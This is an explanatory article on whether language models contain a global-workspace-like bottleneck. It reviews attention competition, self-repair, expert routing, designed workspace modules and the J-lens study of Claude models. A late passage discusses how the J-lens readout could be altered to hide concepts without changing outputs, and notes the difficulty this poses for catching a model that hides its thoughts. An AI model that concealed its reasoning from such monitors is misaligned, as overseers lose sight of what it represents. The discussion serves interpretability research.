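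Suppose the first group adds 2 to the scores of both "Italy" and "Rome", while the second adds 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a score of 4 and the others have 2. With only these three candidates, the output softmax gives "Italy" 79% of the probability, even though no component has lowered the score of "Rome" or "Spain". Most of the individual mechanisms could not do the task alone. Some also contributed irrelevant facts. For example, one head kept raising "basketball" after a prompt that asked for Michael Jordan's country.

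The contributions are largely independent, and combining them is closer to adding up votes than to competition. They need no shared decision about which fact matters before they reach the output. The finding is compatible with copy suppression, since a model can add up support for several candidates and then lower one of them. But it means we need not assume that every confident answer won by inhibiting its rivals.

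Removing components gives another reason to doubt that a single gate controls the answer. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer made another compensate even in models trained without dropout.

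This self-repair has several causes. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it in the naming task to L10H7 and L11H10, which suppress the correct name less once the name movers stop predicting it. Another cause is the backup heads, which attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more when the copying stops. The backup heads and name movers are in a kind of rivalry, but both favour the same answer.

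Normalisation can also hide the damage from removing a component. If an answer has strength 8 alongside another feature of strength 3, removing a head that supplies half the answer's strength would leave 4. The normalised answer would fall only from 0.94 to 0.80, because the whole stream has become shorter. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that the final normalisation step accounts for part of self-repair, and that the repair is imperfect and noisy. When an experimenter removes a suspected bottleneck and sees little change, the model may therefore have used another route, or normalisation may have scaled up what was left of the signal.

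### From the next word to general access

Most of this competition is over which token the model will output next. In GPT-2, attention head L10H7 affected prediction error mainly through its direct effect on the output, rather than through later components. When the head makes "love" a less likely prediction, "love" stays in the cache, where other heads can still read it.

Concepts can also remain detectable when a model is prompted to suppress them. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect such concepts from the activations of three models with 81–82% accuracy. This doesn't support the idea that suppression removes a concept from the network, though it also doesn't show that the model can still reason with the concept.

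To show that contents inside the model compete for general access, researchers would first need evidence that these contents inhibit one another according to their strength. They could keep the text the same, strengthen one concept inside the model and check whether another weakens, then repeat the test in the opposite direction. The pairs should include concepts that are not alternative answers to the same question, because otherwise researchers might find only another circuit for choosing the next word. Changing the task should also be able to reverse the result.

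The loss would then have to affect many uses of a concept at once. For example, after the prompt about the iPhone, researchers could ask separate copies of the model where the developer has its headquarters, who founded it and what else it makes. If "Google" had won general access, all the answers should concern Google, and strengthening "Apple" inside the model should switch them all to Apple. If some answers concerned Google and others Apple, or if switching each answer took a different intervention, the model would be resolving the conflict separately for each question.

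## Expert routing compared with specialists competing for a workspace

The components described so far run on every token, but in a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks only a few sub-networks to run on each one. This looks much like workspace theory, because specialists compete for a fixed number of places. However, the router selects which sub-networks will run, whereas in workspace theory the competition is between results that specialists have already produced.

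### From router scores to the stream

A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of the MLP. It contains many smaller networks, the experts, which all have the same internal design. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the usual computation. The router gives every expert a score, typically by multiplying the normalised stream x by a learned vector for that expert:

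score(i) = r(i) · x

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Their weights often come from a softmax over the kept scores alone, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what these experts compute:

weight(i) = exp(score(i)) / Σ exp(score(j)), with j running over the chosen experts

output = Σ weight(i) × expert(i)(x)

The layer then adds this output to the residual stream, just as it would add the output of an MLP.

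Suppose a small layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and k is two. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The third does not run, although its score is only 0.1 below the second's. If its score rises to 1.1, it replaces the second expert and gets a weight of 0.29. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, so it has no such cut-off.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Pro version has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts, of which six run for each token. Each layer also has one shared expert, which runs for every token. Designers add shared experts to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1.55 trillion of them in the experts, but it uses only 49 billion for each token. The smaller Flash version has 256 routed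 experts per layer and also runs six per token.

In the first three layers of both versions, a fixed hash function assigns each token to experts according to the token's identity, so the experts don't compete. The token "bank" goes to the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about money.

In the other layers, training has to keep the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Otherwise the experts that receive no tokens learn nothing, and the chips that hold the busy ones become overloaded. An older method adds a penalty to the training loss when experts are used unevenly. DeepSeek-V4 relies mainly on a bias that is added to each expert's score when the layer chooses experts, but not when it weights their outputs. Each adjustment during training lowers the bias of an overused expert by 0.001 and raises that of an underused one by the same amount. After 50 adjustments,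 an overused expert would lose a lead of 0.1 over an underused one if the scores themselves didn't change. DeepSeek-V4 also uses a very weak penalty to discourage extreme imbalance within a single text.

Some designs cap the number of tokens each expert can process, a limit called expert capacity. If the router sends each of 1,024 tokens to eight of 64 experts, the average expert receives 128 tokens. A 25% margin sets the limit at 160. If the router sends 200 tokens to the same expert, it drops 40 of them. A dropped token still gets the output of any other experts that processed it. If there are none, its stream passes through the layer unchanged. Tokens therefore compete for space in a busy expert, and the result can depend on unrelated texts in the same batch. But a dropped token only misses some processing, and later layers can still read its contents.

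In a variant that Google researchers proposed in 2022, each expert selects the 128 tokens that score highest for it, which balances the load exactly. Several experts may select the same token, and some tokens may get no expert. The method is awkward for generating text because a token's selection can depend on later tokens that don't exist yet.

### What the experts specialise in

Herbst and colleagues tested whether people can describe an expert's job in a sentence. They had a language model label every expert in 14 layers across three models, based on the 20 passages in which each expert added most to the stream. In a separate check, a language model used each label to tell passages where the expert had been active from passages where other experts in the layer had been. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. One expert handles chemical suffixes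 such as "-amine", another closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and one responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues also generated new sentences from the labels for 30 experts in OLMoE, a fully open model. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it idle 80% of the time. Experts in late layers favoured narrow groups of words much more than broad topics, so they describe these experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks.

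However, a label based on an expert's 20 strongest passages could miss its other functions. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert typically covers several unrelated "micro-domains", which are narrow features of different subjects. So an expert that closes LaTeX brackets might also do something unrelated to typesetting.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts by how much each added to the layer's output, including the router's weight. They did this separately for each kind of text, such as medicine or code, and kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while different kinds shared 15–24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

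Most experts contained important neurons for several domains. But in each layer, 13–23% of the experts held an unusually large share of the neurons exclusive to any one domain. Their share of that domain's routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other domains' routing. This mix of shared and specialised experts helps explain why some researchers find domain experts and others don't. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), routing follows the geometry of the residual stream, so an expert may appear to specialise in a subject only because texts on that subject have similar activations.

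Experts are also more specialised in some models than in others. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured how much weight each expert received on Hebrew and English tokens. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of the experts received measurably more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, within the same category of content, multiple-choice and free-answer texts shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Task demands may therefore affect which parts of the network the model uses. But the texts also differed, so the comparison does not cleanly test whether current goals control this. A better test would keep the text fixed and change only an earlier instruction.

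### How much work a few experts do

Some experts seem to do far more than others, despite the pressure towards equal use. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call a standing committee, a group of experts that ranks near the top in almost every subject. They looked for one in each layer of three models, using multiple-choice questions from nine fields. The table shows three of those layers.

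| Model and layer | Committee size | Share of experts in the layer | Share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 of 64 | 6% | 70.5% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 of 64 | 3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 of 128 | 4% | 67.0% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a committee even though it has two shared experts for common work. Wang and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer of this model at a time. In the three layers they highlight, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third.

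These figures probably understate how much routing depends on the subject. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token is likely to come at the same point in the same format whether the subject is law or chemistry. Zhou and colleagues, who counted all the tokens, found much larger differences between domains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the damage with the effect of suppressing other experts, chosen at random or used equally often.

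*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) gives separate evidence that some experts matter across different kinds of text. The same few stood out on English, Chinese, mathematics and code, and removing them from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 made the output repetitive and destroyed the models' reasoning. But an expert can be indispensable without controlling the other experts' access to a workspace. It might, for instance, keep activations within a range that later layers depend on.

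Wang and colleagues suggest that load balancing counteracts a concentration that training would otherwise produce. If so, the committees are the concentration that remains despite load balancing. They are still quite unlike the winner of a workspace competition, because their members rank highly across subjects, whereas a workspace should change its contents when something more relevant appears.

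### Choosing processors and choosing results

Expert routing reverses the order of events that workspace theory describes.

| | Workspace theory | Expert routing |
|---|---|---|
| When selection happens | After specialists have produced results | Before the experts run |
| What a loser has | A result that stays local | No result |
| Places | One content at a time in the neuronal version | Six routed experts per layer and token in DeepSeek-V4 |
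| What happens to the winners' results | The workspace broadcasts them to many specialists | The layer adds them together in one position's stream |
| Frequent winners | They can keep winning while they are relevant | Load balancing discourages them |

The order matters because the router selects experts before they run, so an unselected expert has no content with which to compete. In contrast, people's brains respond to the meaning of some words that they fail to notice, so those words were processed before they lost the competition for the workspace. An unselected expert's output also can't override the router's choice, as a loud bang captures a person's attention, because the router scores experts without running them. It can only estimate from the residual stream which experts will be useful. If it underestimates one and leaves it out, the layer never receives the output that would have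 shown the mistake.

Experts compete for a limited number of places, so one more can be selected only if another is left out. This competition is between processors, not between pieces of information. If two selected experts produce conflicting results, both results are added to the residual stream, weighted by the router. Attention heads with conflicting outputs also both add to the stream. The information that an unselected expert would have processed stays in the stream, where the shared expert, attention heads and later layers can read it.

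Experts also compete separately at each layer. A token in DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes through 61 layers and uses 366 routed experts in total, and the next token starts the process again. In a workspace, by contrast, the same content could stay in place for as long as a task required it. Load balancing acts on averages over many tokens, so it doesn't directly determine any single choice of expert. An expert can win easily whenever it fits, as long as it doesn't win too often overall.

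DeepSeek-V4 does have a narrower stage elsewhere. Its residual stream consists of four parallel strands, which together hold 28,672 numbers per position in the Pro version, but each layer receives a mixture of the strands containing only 7,168 numbers. The model computes the mixing weights from the stream's current contents. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, each layer receives as many numbers as the stream holds. But each layer of DeepSeek-V4 makes its own mixture, so information obscured in one may be clearer in the next.

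### Modules that compete to write

A neural network can also come much closer to the theory if designers build a small store into it. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced direct communication between modules with a few shared memory slots. All the modules first update their own states, then compete to write to the slots, and finally all read from them.

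The competition works like attention, with queries from the slots and keys from the modules. An ordinary softmax lets several modules contribute to a slot, but the competition can also be restricted so that only the k modules with the highest scores can write. Each query depends on what the slot already holds, so earlier contents affect what enters next. This is close to the state-dependent attention that Butlin and colleagues require.

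The number of slots stays small even when there are many modules, so the computation needed for communication grows linearly with the number of modules rather than quadratically. Goyal and colleagues argue that limiting the slots also encourages modules to specialise and helps coordinate them. In their example, a car's module for detecting a child on the street can override the one that normally handles steering.

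In the transformer version, however, the "modules" are positions in the text rather than networks with different skills. When the model generates text, it can also keep a small separate workspace for each position, instead of one for the whole system, so that earlier positions don't receive information from later ones.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters built to test whether a network uses the workspace it contains. The model answers questions about small worlds of people, objects and places, and its modules have access to different facts. One module can read only who holds each object, and another only where each person is. Two more have no facts to read but still compete for the workspace.

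The model runs four rounds for each token of an answer. In each round, every module writes a packet of 640 numbers. A softmax divides the weight among the four packets and an empty "null" option, which lets the model broadcast little or nothing. All the modules receive the same weighted mixture, which can guide their next lookup. For the question "Where is the football?", the first module can supply the holder's name, and the second can use that name to find the place.

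Accuracy alone would not show that this happens, because the first module could work out the whole answer and send it for the second to pass on. He and Wu therefore swapped in a packet from another world. In the original world, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is at the hospital. In the other world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer should still be "room" if the second module ignores the foreign packet, "kitchen" if it only relays an answer, and "hospital" if it takes Bill's name from the packet and looks him up in its own memory.

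Swapping one packet produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. When He and Wu left the foreign packet in place but restored the second module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in all but one case. Inserting only the altered queries, without the foreign packet, reproduced the effect of the swap in all but one case. The broadcast therefore changes the answer by changing what the receiving module looks up.

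In another version, three modules used the same packet. One stored people's locations, another their colours and the third their access rights. A single swap made all three combine the new name with their own facts in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the swap. This is good evidence of broadcast in the theory's sense, where several processes use one message in different ways.

The competition mattered much less. In four models with the same design but less training, the module with the needed fact received 96–99.5% of the weight on average at the critical step. These weights depended very little on the particular world, so the type of question seems to have determined in advance which module won. He and Wu also trained models in which each module and the null option always received a fifth of the weight. These models answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the 98.0%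 for the models with competition. Swapping a single packet had somewhat less effect in the fixed-weight models, but swapping the packets from three rounds worked equally well in both kinds of model.

AFGW is a weak test of whether competition is needed, because only one module has the missing fact and 640 numbers can hold a mixture of messages. Competition might become necessary if many modules had useful but incompatible messages. Still, the result shows that a network can broadcast a message and use it without modules competing for access.

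### A broadcast that the model bypasses

Building a workspace into a network doesn't guarantee that the trained network will use it. He and Wu trained two models with the same kinds of parts as AFGW, including four modules, a competition with a null option and a broadcast to every module. This time, one module could read all the facts, and the part that produced the answer could read the workspace directly.

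Both models answered every test question correctly. Swapping the broadcast that the modules received for one from another question changed none of 2,048 answers, and removing everything they received from the workspace left 98.5% correct. The module with all the facts had carried out both steps itself. The workspace was still somewhat useful for holding results for output, because cutting the output's access to it made 405 answers wrong. The table compares these models with others from the same experiments. Each swap replaced messages from several rounds.

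| Model | Correct normally | Correct with nothing from the workspace reaching the modules | Main result of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFGW | 98.0% | 23.8% | Combines the message with its own facts (97.7%) |
| AFGW with equal weights | 97.7% | 24.2% | Combines the message with its own facts (97.7%) |
| AFGW variant trained to relay | 99.8% | 8.8% | Passes on the other world's answer (99.8%) |
| One module reads everything | 100% | 98.5% | No change |

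AFGW closes these routes by splitting the facts between two modules and keeping the output from reading the workspace. Without such barriers, a model can bypass the workspace, but it doesn't always do so. In other versions of AFGW, either the sending or the receiving module could read all the facts, and the models still combined the broadcast with the receiver's memory in about 97% of cases. Training data also had a strong effect. When He and Wu made the receiver's facts unreliable in only a quarter of the training examples, a model whose sending module could read everything learned to relay complete answers.

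A bypass can also make a workspace look unused when the model does use it. He and Wu gave two models a second connection between the fact-reading modules and trained them with the workspace switched off half the time. When the workspace was switched off after training, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But swapping a packet made 76 and 134 answers combine the new message with the receiver's facts, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

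He and Wu applied the same method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer not designed around a workspace. The model first named an object's owner and then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised the number of answers with the new person's code from 12 to 71 out of 128, so later attention had used the swapped name to search the table. But when they replaced the name's cached keys and values with averages, the model still gave 69 correct answers, down from 100, so it had other ways to find the owner.

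## A small set of reportable concepts in the middle layers

He and Wu built a workspace into a small model and then tested whether the model used it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues instead searched existing language models for a workspace that nobody had designed. They started from reportability, which experimenters usually rely on to recognise conscious access in people. Their method picks out internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word. They measured how many of these states are active at once and how much of the model's work depends on them. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its width is not public, so the illustrative calculations here again use the dimensions of Qwen3-8B.

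### From a small nudge to a word

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one position in layer ℓ. The change travels up through the remaining layers, and through attention to later positions, until it alters the final vectors from which the model computes its output scores. If the nudge is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes that effect. In a model with a stream of 4,096 numbers, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages many such tables:

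J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the stream at the top of the network, at the same position or a later one. The average covers all these pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final steps, with U as the unembedding matrix:

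lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

This ranks tokens by how much h, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to output them now or later. Each row of U · J(ℓ) is the direction in the stream for one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call that token's J-lens vector.

Averaging across texts separates a general disposition to say a word from an effect that depends on one context. If a nudge in direction A raises the later score of "basketball" by 2 in one text out of ten and does nothing in the other nine, its average effect is 0.2. If a nudge in direction B raises the score by 1 in all ten, its average effect is 1, so the lens ranks B above A as a sign of "basketball".

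An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer. It works well near the top of the network but badly lower down. The tuned lens, another older method, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it shows the final answer in place of intermediate steps. For a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the network, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

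Qwen3-8B would have 37 J-lens vectors for every dimension of its stream, normally enough to add up to any activation at all, so the J-space cannot be a separate compartment of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce without any negative weights:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a at or above zero

They usually set k to 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the nearest sum of this kind, and the remainder is the rest of the activation.

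In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's top words are mostly noise. From about 38% of the way up the network, the readouts concentrate on a few words, and the same word tends to stay on top from one position to the next. Above about 92%, the readouts switch to the token that the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues treat the layers between these two points as the possible workspace. They leave open whether the earlier layers contain nothing reportable or the average Jacobian is too crude to read them from so far below the output.

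### About 25 active directions

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active concepts in each activation by reconstructing it from J-lens vectors, added one at a time. They stopped when the next vector improved the fit by less than a vector from an equally large set of random directions would. The count was near zero in the first third of the network and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle band. With that many vectors, the J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the random directions did.

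The counting procedure does not fix k in advance, so looking for sparse sums did not guarantee a small number. The count could have been 5 or 200, and the same procedure returned almost nothing in the early layers. The interventions described below do fix k in advance.

The comparison with random directions is needed because a large enough collection of directions always contains some that fit by chance. For an arbitrary vector of 4,096 numbers, the best 25 of 151,936 random directions together account for about 9% of the variance. The comparison therefore rules out the possibility that the J-lens vectors fit only because there are so many of them.

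This count does not rule out weaker contents. In this example, the 25th random direction would add about 0.3% of the variance, so a J-lens vector that added less would not count, even if later layers used it. The J-lens vectors also include many near-duplicates, so they cover the space less evenly than random directions do. This makes random directions a stricter baseline than chance would be for such a clustered set, and the true number may be above 25. A rotated copy of the J-lens vectors would be a fairer comparison because it keeps the angles between them. Gurnee and colleagues used one as a control when they studied attention heads, but not for this count.

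The J-space is also larger than the 10% figure suggests, because variance depends on squared length. A component with 10% of the variance has about 32% of the vector's length. Still, most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space. The researchers checked this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations into a large dictionary of features. Excluding features that simply trigger the next token, at most about 15% of its features lined up with a few J-lens vectors. Features outside the J-space often did bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

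### Six words from a list of eighty

Twenty-five active word directions may not represent 25 separate concepts. For a more practical measure, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and read the J-lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any layer of the band.

When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. Only one or two were present at a single layer, 79% of the way up the model. The total across layers was higher because different layers held different words at the same position.

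Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After the model had read only "shark", its readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within a few items, nearly all 80 words on such a list had appeared somewhere in the band, including ones the model had not reached yet. Words stayed present long after the model had read them, as long as the list stayed in the same category. When a list moved from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour, and the animals were mostly gone within a few words.

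This is the best evidence so far of both limited capacity and competition inside a trained transformer, but the method exaggerates the competition. A word can fall out of the top 25 because other words' scores have risen, even if its own has not changed. Prediction could also explain much of the pattern. A J-lens vector measures how disposed the model is to say a word now or later, and in a list of animals any animal is a plausible next item. Once the colours begin, animals become less likely, so their scores could fall without any inhibition from the colours. A better test would be to tell the model at the start that it will have to answer a question about the animals at the end, so that they remain relevant while it reads the colours. A word that drops out of the readout also stays in the model's cache.

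Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the capacity as "a few dozen concepts at a time", which fits the count of active vectors but not the lists. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two groups of researchers whom Anthropic invited to respond to the findings disagree about the count. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 is too high, since several tokens may be aspects of one item, and they suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind". Patrick Butlin and three co-authors worry that 25 is too low, because the lens misses any concept that has no token of its own.

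Both kinds of error occur. One feature in Sonnet 4.5 pointed to four tokens for one idea: "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit". The word "blackmail" takes more than one token, so the lens registered it only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extended lens with directions for about 12,700 whole words, and it identified "blackmail" directly. Longer phrases would need further methods. Even a perfect list of concepts would not reveal how they fit together, since "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. The list experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers chose the items. It found one or two unrelated words per layer, which is much closer to the theory's limit than 25 is.

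### Exchanging one thought for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small component affects the model's answers by exchanging one J-lens vector for another and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The word "spider" is not in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", but it appears in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

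Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the answer. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", the first swap would change the answer directly, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

These tests show that J-lens vectors matter, but other parts of the activation might matter just as much. To check, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about the same concept and subtracting an average over other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately in two tasks. In one, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. In the other, it answered questions that required an unspoken middle step.

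| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five outputs | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming task, and about 10–15% in the two-step questions. In the naming task, the researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size, so a weaker swap does not explain why the remainder failed. The last row of the table is especially relevant to whether the J-space is a bottleneck. Swapping the remainder changed the two-step answer in more than a quarter of cases, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept the swap from altering the J-space. Most of the remainder's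 influence therefore went through the J-space.

The model can also use the same concept for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" with an identical intervention each time changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This fits the theory's idea of broadcast well, but swaps worked most often for countries. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, including 42 of 48 for countries and none for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the overall total to 101. Swaps usually failed where the original concept had been weak in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that the lens misses.

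### What the model can do without it

Some tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language can therefore lie outside the J-space, or lie inside it without affecting how the model continues the passage. The J-space still comes closer than the residual stream as a whole to meeting the test that only winners are broadcast, since information outside the J-space seems to have narrower uses.

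Whether a concept enters this set can depend on the task. To continue a text whose lines break at a consistent width, the model has to track how many characters each line contains, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at many positions, and swapping them changed the answer. Numbers appeared at even more positions when the model had to give only the first letter of the number, although it never wrote the number itself.

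Direct instructions also changed the J-space. When the model was told to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared at the top of the readout. Telling it to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the J-space but barely changed a separate measure of the programming language outside it, whereas real Python code changed that measure strongly. Goals therefore change the J-space without a matching change in the rest of the representation.

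This control is sometimes weak, however. Just mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about it hardly helped keep it out. The model was better at keeping the concept out when the instruction called it irrelevant.

The researchers also removed much of the J-space contents at once by deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the heaviest setting. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a passage barely declined. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning.

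The experiment removed only ten directions, fewer than half of the typical 25, so Anthropic overstates it by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. The model may have used the remaining directions for the tasks it could still do. The damage also does not divide simply between memory and reasoning. The model kept its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but did much worse on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering a choice of answers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

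One experiment hints at a more specific use for J-space content in the lower part of the band, which is to help the model hold back an obvious answer. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept. For example, a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. Deleting "France" in the lower part of the band had almost no effect when the model had to name the country described, but when it had to name a different one, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Deleting "France" near the top of the band made the model less likely to say it in either task.

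### Amplifiers and relays

A workspace needs many processes that can read it. To test for them, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its response. In the middle band, the response to J-lens vectors rose to roughly ten times the response to random directions, while the response to the output directions of individual MLP neurons stayed close to the random level. They also searched an equal mixture of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from neighbouring layers for the direction that best matched each MLP neuron's weights. The best match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the band and 60–65% within it.

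Attention heads carry these contents between positions. The researchers scored every head in the band on how strongly it passes on J-lens vectors and how well it keeps them distinct, then selected the top 1%. When they switched off these heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of other heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the other heads.

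Switching off the relay heads had a much larger effect on reporting. In another test, the researchers inserted a J-lens vector while the model read a prompt, then asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with all heads working and 9% without the relay heads. Switching off other heads did not cause a similar drop.

Butlin and his co-authors in the external commentary are not convinced that this is one shared mechanism. The lens selects directions that influence the output, so it would tend to find them even if each worked through a different mechanism. The scores for the relay heads are averages, so a head could score well while carrying only some of the concepts. This matters for a capacity limit because, if arithmetic and creative writing use separate sets of reportable concepts, each set might have its own limit, and a total of 25 would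 not describe a single stage. Switching off one set of heads damaged reports of many concepts, which favours a common route, but tests on individual heads and concepts would be more conclusive.

### Directions the model never uses

The activation vectors that a language model produces on real text fill only a small part of the space available to them. A Jacobian also measures how the model would respond to changes that move an activation outside that part. Those responses could be different without affecting what the model does on real text, but the J-lens includes them in its average.

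Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, prove that, under some technical conditions, this makes the readout almost arbitrary. Changing how a network would respond off the path can change the J-lens freely without changing the network's behaviour on real text. They also showed this in practice by training a small add-on that erased concepts from the readout without changing the model's outputs.

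One repair is to keep only the slopes along the path. If activations are sums of separate features, this version of the lens compares the model's average output when a feature is present with its average output when the feature is absent. But Mackey and colleagues found that it performed much worse than the original, because much of the signal cancelled out in the middle and late layers. Part of the ordinary J-lens's success therefore comes from directions that the model's real activations do not follow.

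This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the lens to catch a model that has learned to hide its thoughts. It matters less for the capacity figures, since nothing suggests that Sonnet 4.5's training shaped its responses to fool the lens. Still, two models that behaved identically could in principle have different counts, so the count of 25 does not depend on behaviour alone. The swaps are some evidence that the readout is not arbitrary in practice, because exchanging "spider" for "ant" would otherwise be unlikely to give the number of legs on an ant. But a swap may push an activation off the path, so evidence obtained without the lens is particularly useful. One such measurement, using ambiguous inputs, also shows a change at about 38% of depth.

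### Reportability by design

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. The J-lens starts from what a model is disposed to say, so he is not surprised that its contents support report, reasoning and use in many tasks. He argues that a theory that identifies consciousness with reportability cannot fail if it is tested on reports. He also points out that the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure.

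Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link was expected by construction in the experiments on verbal report. The objection is weaker for the other results, because those experiments could have failed. The definition of the J-lens does not fix how many words will be active at once. It also does not guarantee that the remainder of a concept vector, which has most of the variance, will lose nearly all its effect on two-step answers when it cannot alter the J-space.

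However, Hoel's point limits what the capacity figures mean, because they describe only contents that the model could put into words. If many parts of the network share a signal that has no verbal form, that signal would be outside the J-space, and a count of J-lens vectors would leave it out.

He is also right that the upper edge of the band is partly a matter of judgement. The lens still gives clear readouts above 92% of depth, but Gurnee and colleagues exclude these readouts because they mostly match the next token. They concede that their choice was somewhat post hoc and that they have no principled way to tell a workspace content from a planned output. They counted a list word as present if it appeared anywhere in the band, so moving the edge could also change the figure of six.

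### Results from other models

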